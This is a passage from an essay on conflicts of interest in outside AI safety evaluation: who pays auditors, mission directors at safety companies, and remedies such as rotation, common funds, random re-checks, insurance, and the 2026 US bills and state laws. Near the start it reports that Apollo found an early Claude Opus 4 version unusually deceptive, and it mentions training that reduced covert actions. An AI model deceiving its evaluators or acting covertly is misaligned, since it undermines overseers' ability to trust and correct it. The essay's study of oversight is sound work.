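Evaluators can reply that they have influenced developers in other ways. The closest case to a blocked release is an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo found unusually deceptive. In its report on the model, Anthropic wrote that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version, but it was still training the model and might have done so without the advice.

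Apollo and OpenAI developed a training method that reduced covert actions, at least in tests. METR's criticism led Anthropic to plan changes to how it reports on the risks of automated research. In both cases an evaluator changed what a developer did, though not whether it released a model. Evaluators may also have prevented some harm without the public knowing, since a developer that fixes a fault before release has little reason to announce it.

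They can also reply that a legislature can more easily require an evaluation that people already know how to do, so voluntary work may lead to compulsory checks instead of replacing them. That reply is stronger for evaluators who support binding rules than for those who present voluntary testing as enough.

Apollo's assessment inside OpenAI has tested both sides of the argument. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly what limited Apollo's work as an essential condition of the assessment. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

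Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo used its right to complain. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation.

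Apollo has publicly criticised OpenAI despite working closely with it, which is good evidence that Apollo hasn't simply become its advocate. But the critics also have a point, because Apollo accepted terms it considered inadequate, and OpenAI could present the programme as keeping its safety commitments before any evaluator had reported a finding. If Apollo left, the programme would lose some credibility, but the public might not get two reports.

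### What a public benefit corporation can do

A company can also try to protect its mission through its legal form. In an ordinary company, directors are expected to serve the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may also pursue the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

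Directors must balance these interests, but the law doesn't fix how much each one counts. A board could defend either selling training environments to fund safety research or refusing to sell them. Delaware also lets only shareholders sue over the balance, so the people the mission is meant to protect can't enforce it. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares.

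The public benefit corporation (PBC) form may make less difference than its name suggests. In the comments on Hobbhahn's essay, one reader noted that ordinary companies can often justify spending on a mission as good for long-term profits, and thought the PBC form made it slightly harder to raise money. A member of the safety start-up Fulcrum Research replied that it had raised its first money as a PBC and no investor had seemed to care. This is reassuring for founders who fear the form will put investors off, but it also suggests that investors don't expect it to cost them much.

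As a further safeguard, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who may put the mission first and must be independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats in January 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo took the mission seat. The table shows how much power mission directors would have if every director voted and a simple majority decided everything.

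| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Their share of votes | Allies they need to pass a proposal | Allies they need to block one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 1 |

The mission directors could not stop a decision on their own at any board size. They would be weakest on a board of five, just before Apollo would have to add the other mission seat.

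In its announcement, Apollo didn't explain who appoints mission directors, who can remove them, or what happens if investors disagree with one. It mentioned no veto. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards. Luthien's charter also provides for a mission director, chosen by a separate body, but the company put off the appointment without setting a deadline. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes, so for now its mission depends mainly on them.

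Giving mission directors more power could backfire. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines three companies that raised money from investors but allowed people the investors couldn't choose to put a mission ahead of profit. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power over the brand's social mission. In 2021, that board decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee, over Unilever's objections. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

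OpenAI's board failed in a similar way in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. He soon returned, and all but one of the original directors left. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) credits the reversal to Microsoft, which was an investor and a supplier, and to employees whom OpenAI couldn't replace. Neither needed a majority on the board to bring it about. Anthropic, the third company, lets a large enough majority of its shareholders remove the people who guard its mission. Fried and Reiter think this lowers the risk of another Ben & Jerry's but also makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

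Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Apollo's mission directors are a minority, so they seem more likely to do too little than too much. Even if these directors won a vote, investors could refuse to invest more, and a developer could cancel its contract.

Much of the drift that Hobbhahn fears would probably come from decisions that directors don't usually vote on, such as whether a monitor should also flag sloppy code or whether to add one test of general ability to a developer's order. To notice the change, a mission director would have to ask regularly how much of the staff's time and the company's income came from each kind of work.

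## Which rules and ways of paying weaken the conflict?

Even if a safety company's directors put its mission first, a developer can take its business elsewhere after a critical report. Rules that also bind the developer can reduce what the company loses by being candid. An auditor that cares only about money will be candid only if the expected cost of being caught hiding problems is greater than the expected cost of losing the client. A rule can help by making the auditor more likely to be caught or by reducing what it loses when it annoys the client.

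The table applies several remedies to the earlier example, in which a candid report has a 50% chance of losing the client and a softened one has a 5% chance of being exposed. The figures for the effects of rotation, re-checks and a common fund are invented.

| Arrangement | What changes in the example | How much the auditor's reputation must be worth before candour pays |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor also sells the client tools | The client is worth $7 million in profit | $70 million |
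| The auditor sells the client only audits | The client is worth $1 million | $10 million |
| The developer must change auditors every two years | The client is worth $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Another team re-checks some audits | The chance of exposure rises to 15% | $3.3 million |
| A common fund assigns and pays the auditor | The chance that candour loses the auditor work falls to 5% | $1 million |
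| A fund assigns auditors and re-checks their work | Both chances change | $0.3 million |

### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

The cheapest remedy is disclosure, where the auditor publishes who paid it, how much, and which of its staff own shares in the developer. This helps readers judge how far to trust the report, but the developer still chooses who gets next year's contract.

Disclosure also helps less when every auditor has the same conflict of interest. In the earlier example, half the auditors were lenient, and a system with a clean report had about a 10% chance of being unsafe. If all the auditors disclosed that the developer paid them, readers still couldn't tell the strict ones from the lenient ones, and the chance would stay at about 10%. Disclosure is more useful when it reveals an unusual tie, such as OpenAI's ownership of most of the FrontierMath problems.

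The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in 2025, goes further by setting minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes its main requirements. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can study its internals. They need enough computing power and time to follow up what they find. They must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented, and be open about their methods.

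These conditions make it harder for a developer to get a mild report by allowing only a narrow test or a few days to run it. An evaluator can cite the standard and refuse such limits. But Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work. The standard therefore can't be applied to a developer that lets no evaluator in.

AEF-1 also doesn't remove the evaluator's dependence on what the developer supplies. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and asked who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access. They treated philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider could withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling these resources were at most partly independent. By this measure,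 METR is only partly independent of the companies that have given it access and tokens, although it takes no fees from them.

### Recusal, cooling-off periods and rotation

Recusal keeps people with a personal stake out of an evaluation. Under AEF-1, people may not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Recusal also leaves fewer experts to choose from in a field that already has few.

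Recusing staff who own shares in OpenAI leaves the firm's own conflict of interest in place, because the firm may still need OpenAI's next contract. Recusal also doesn't address friendships between evaluators and developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the two groups often move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on overseeing frontier AI, would apply a similar rule to whole firms. A developer couldn't hire a company for its yearly compliance audit if either had a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic has kept its shares in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but it could still audit Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large contract for safety tools would count.

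Cooling-off periods deal with rewards that come later, such as a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply both to auditors who join a developer and to developer staff who become auditors, since the latter may end up auditing their own work. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its embedded assessments. These periods delay the reward without cancelling it, so a six-month wait may matter little to an evaluator who expects valuable shares afterward. A longer wait means skilled people spend more time working outside the field.

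Rotation replaces the auditor after a set time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends it to reduce the bias that comes from familiarity. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that British listed companies already have to change auditors. Rotation also reduces the financial incentive to be lenient, because an auditor in its last year has no renewal to lose. However, each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. And because few firms are qualified, an auditor may expect the same client back in a few years, which still gives it a reason to be lenient.

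### Separating audits from tools

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

In the example, this rule cuts the reputation the auditor needs from $70 million to $10 million, because most of the profit came from tools. An auditor could still sell monitors to banks and hospitals, and that income would give it more to lose if outsiders caught it softening a report. Apollo Research could keep selling Watcher to ordinary businesses, but it would have to choose between auditing a developer and selling that developer a monitor.

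The developer bears much of the cost of separating these services, because a second company would have to learn much of what the auditor already knew. Some organisations plan to keep related services together. MLCommons (2026), which develops AI benchmarks, announced a programme that would sell developers both practice tests for improving their models and official tests that produce verified results. Practice can make models safer, but it also makes the developer a regular customer of the organisation that officially tests its models.

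Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would recommend corrections and then judge whether the developer's response was adequate. The bill requires the Department of Commerce to write the conflict-of-interest rules, which would determine whether an IVO could also sell help with those corrections.

### A cap on income from one client

A cap on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client is meant to ensure that the auditor can afford to lose any client. An auditor whose only clients are four frontier developers paying equal fees gets 25% of its income from each, well above the 10 or 15% at which financial rule-makers start to worry. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and ten to get down to 10%.

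The auditor could make up the difference with other work. If each of the four developers pays $1 million, the auditor needs about $2.7 million more to meet a 15% cap, or $6 million more to meet a 10% cap. It might earn that much by auditing hospitals' AI systems or selling monitors to businesses. But a cap would then push specialists in extreme risks towards ordinary customers, who, according to Hobbhahn, can distract a safety company from its mission.

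A cap also favours large consulting and accounting firms, because any one developer is a small client to them. Anthropic already partners with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluations. But a firm's size is weak protection, since Enron provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue. A cap would work better if it also applied to the office or partners in charge of the audit. California's new law on AI verifiers contains no cap, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the matter to regulators.

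### Paying from a common fund

Under the remedies so far, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund that would choose and pay auditors instead. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10–50 million.

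A single developer's contribution would pay for 10 to 50 moderate audits at $1 million each. Cost is therefore not the main obstacle to such a fund, and a much smaller levy could pay for several audits of every frontier developer.

If a fund pays the auditor, a developer that dislikes a report has no contract to cancel, but the auditor has to please whoever runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should start the fund and that an independent non-profit should run it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can complement developers' own tests "where appropriate". If contributions are voluntary, the fund's managers would know that developers could give less after a year of harsh reports.

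Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has the same weakness. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for more.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. American listed companies already have to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, and drug companies pay fees for the government's review of their medicines. Under their proposal, a committee would match evaluators to jobs. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement.

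The fund would pay for completed stages of work, such as delivering the evidence, and its managers wouldn't see the findings, so they couldn't reward a favourable report. Evaluators also wouldn't earn more for finding more failures, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

A developer may cooperate less with an evaluator it didn't choose. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't earn a pass by withholding documents. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. The proposal requires several new institutions. Kalkar and Chowdhury also have an interest in it, because they work at Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation in AI evaluation, and compulsory fees would bring that field more money.

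### Drawing auditors by lot and checking their work

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and surprise re-checks together cut false pollution reports by about 80%. Random assignment prevents a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor with more work, and an auditor who may be re-checked can't count on being the only outsider to see the evidence.

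Repeating one audit in five would add about 20% to the total bill. The second team would also need the same confidential documents, and the developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model the first team tested. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for replications that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. An oversight body would also inspect some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and any that drew credible complaints.

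They would choose among suitably qualified evaluators by rotation or competition. They don't favour a pure lottery, because it could assign a hacking evaluation to experts in biological weapons, who may know little about hacking. If only three firms were qualified, a lottery would also give a developer its favourite a third of the time.

The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version of re-checking. It would let the Department of Commerce order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", but wouldn't require one. An auditor who knows that re-checks are rare has less reason to fear them.

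### Government evaluators

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, at about £66 million a year, so it can publish a critical result without losing a contract. It may still lose access to the next model.

Governments can have their own reasons to be lenient, especially if they want AI companies to invest in their countries. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government evaluators that dropped the word "safety" when it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents shared ways of testing AI as a means to "build trust and support confident adoption". A reliable test can serve that purpose honestly, but a government that wants adoption may not welcome an alarming result.

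Few governments can run such tests alone. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Many countries would therefore rely on another government's evaluators and have little say over what they tested.

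### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers. An insurer would have to judge how dangerous a developer was before setting a price, and it would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger.

If a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm that its policy covers, the insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If a lenient assessor persuades the insurer that the chance is 0.5%, the insurer may charge just $5 million and lose an average of $15 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire a strict assessor, even though the developer would gain from hiring a lenient one.

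Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a disaster that would cost $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The average cost to society is $500 million a year. An insurer that covers at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it will spend no more than that to prevent the disaster. There is also a 98% chance that no such disaster will happen in 20 years, so an insurer that ignored the danger completely would probably look well run throughout that time.

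Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that insurance is poorly suited to systemic and global risks. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, so the premiums of many drivers can pay for the crashes of a few, but a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. A government could promise to cover losses above the insurer's limit, but the insurer would then have no financial reason to prevent those losses. Compulsory insurance works better for leaked data and broken software, because insurers can afford to cover them and they happen often enough for insurers to learn who is careless.

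Some insurers don't want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy from frontier developers to insist on explicit cover for AI risks.

Two of the paper's 48 authors work at the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would probably gain from that recommendation because it writes AI standards and arranges insurance. Doing both could make AIUC strict or lenient, depending on who pays the claims. If AIUC pays them, a lax standard costs it money. A firm that arranges policies for other insurers usually earns a commission on each one while those insurers bear most of the losses, so the firm has less reason to be strict.

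Suppose a business narrowly fails AIUC's standard, and the shortfall adds $500,000 a year to the claims its insurers can expect. If AIUC would earn a $150,000 commission by passing the business anyway, it gains from doing so unless it bears at least 30% of the extra claims ($150,000 ÷ $500,000). The other insurers have good reason to demand that AIUC bear such a share, or to check the standard themselves. A customer who treats AIUC's approval as evidence of safety should ask how much AIUC would lose if that approval were wrong.

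### What the law requires in December 2026

American legislators have mostly chosen outside audits and approved verifiers instead of compulsory insurance.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an outside check? | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, if they are large enough | The developer chooses; the bill sets no fee terms for IVOs |
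| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | The assessed company may pay |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in May 2026 | No | Typically the developer does both |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced. Under the bill, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an IVO, which would judge whether the plans were good enough and report at least every six months.

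In both cases the bill says the developer "shall retain" the outside body, so the developer would choose it. The developer could pay its auditor, but not on terms that depended on the result. That ban does not cover IVOs, whose conflicts of interest the bill leaves to the Department of Commerce. The department would have 180 days to write rules and could license only IVOs that had shown their independence from the AI industry.

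Other parts of the bill would make leniency riskier. IVOs would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer would have less chance to soften it first. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already found the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked.

However, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness. This protection may be justified, because a single claim could bankrupt any evaluator and that risk might keep good firms away. But unlike an insurer, which would risk its capital by missing a danger, an IVO would risk its licence.

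Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers described the bill as having failed. The signed version is milder than the one AI Frontiers described, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system for approving IVOs by 2028, but no developer has to use one. An audit is relevant in court but doesn't decide the case. The law expressly allows an IVO to accept payment "from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a second bill the same day, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

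Connecticut may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in its pilot. A developer that passes an IVO's review can use the result as evidence in a civil case. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable to the developer paying for it.

Illinois has the strictest wording, "financially independent." Read literally, it would bar auditors from taking fees from the developers they audit. A narrower reading would bar them only from holding shares and similar stakes, so developers could still pay their auditors.

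Koivula and Tlaie write that Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes when developers need independent outside assessments. The code calls for developers to give evaluators appropriate access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. A developer could therefore meet the requirement while giving its evaluator little access.

### The argument over private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical rules. Fathom, the non-profit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, notes that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. Under an IVO system, the government would decide how much safety it wanted, and private verifiers would compete to find the best way to measure it.

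Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private firms can pay more and hire faster than most governments, which matters because few people know how to examine a frontier model.

AI Frontiers accepts much of this but objects that developers would still hire their own verifiers. Verifiers would compete for business, and a developer may prefer the least strict one. Credit ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P.

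The disagreement is over whether an IVO would fear the government more than its client. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its whole business if it lost its licence, and only part of it if it lost one developer. But the developer would notice every criticism, while the government would notice leniency only if it checked the IVO's work or something went wrong. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, yet many still filed false reports.

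Congress could keep private verifiers and answer most of this objection by letting the Department of Commerce assign them to developers. The FRONTIER Act would already have the department collect fees from large developers to pay for a public register. The department could collect the verifiers' fees in the same way.

### Has anyone changed who pays?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. As the year ends, there are more detailed proposals but no working scheme. Kalkar and colleagues have designed a compulsory fund, but acknowledge that many of the bodies it would need, including its administrator, "do not yet exist". In September, Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a national clearinghouse to fund and accredit evaluators.

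Frontier developers still choose their own evaluators. OpenAI still offers to pay its assessors, and METR's unpaid work inside Anthropic depends on donors and on Anthropic's consent. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a voluntary accord that keeps this arrangement. California has written into law the model in which the audited company pays its auditor. Illinois may provide the first legal test of an alternative. It has until its first compulsory audits in 2028 to decide whether an auditor can be financially independent of a company that pays it.
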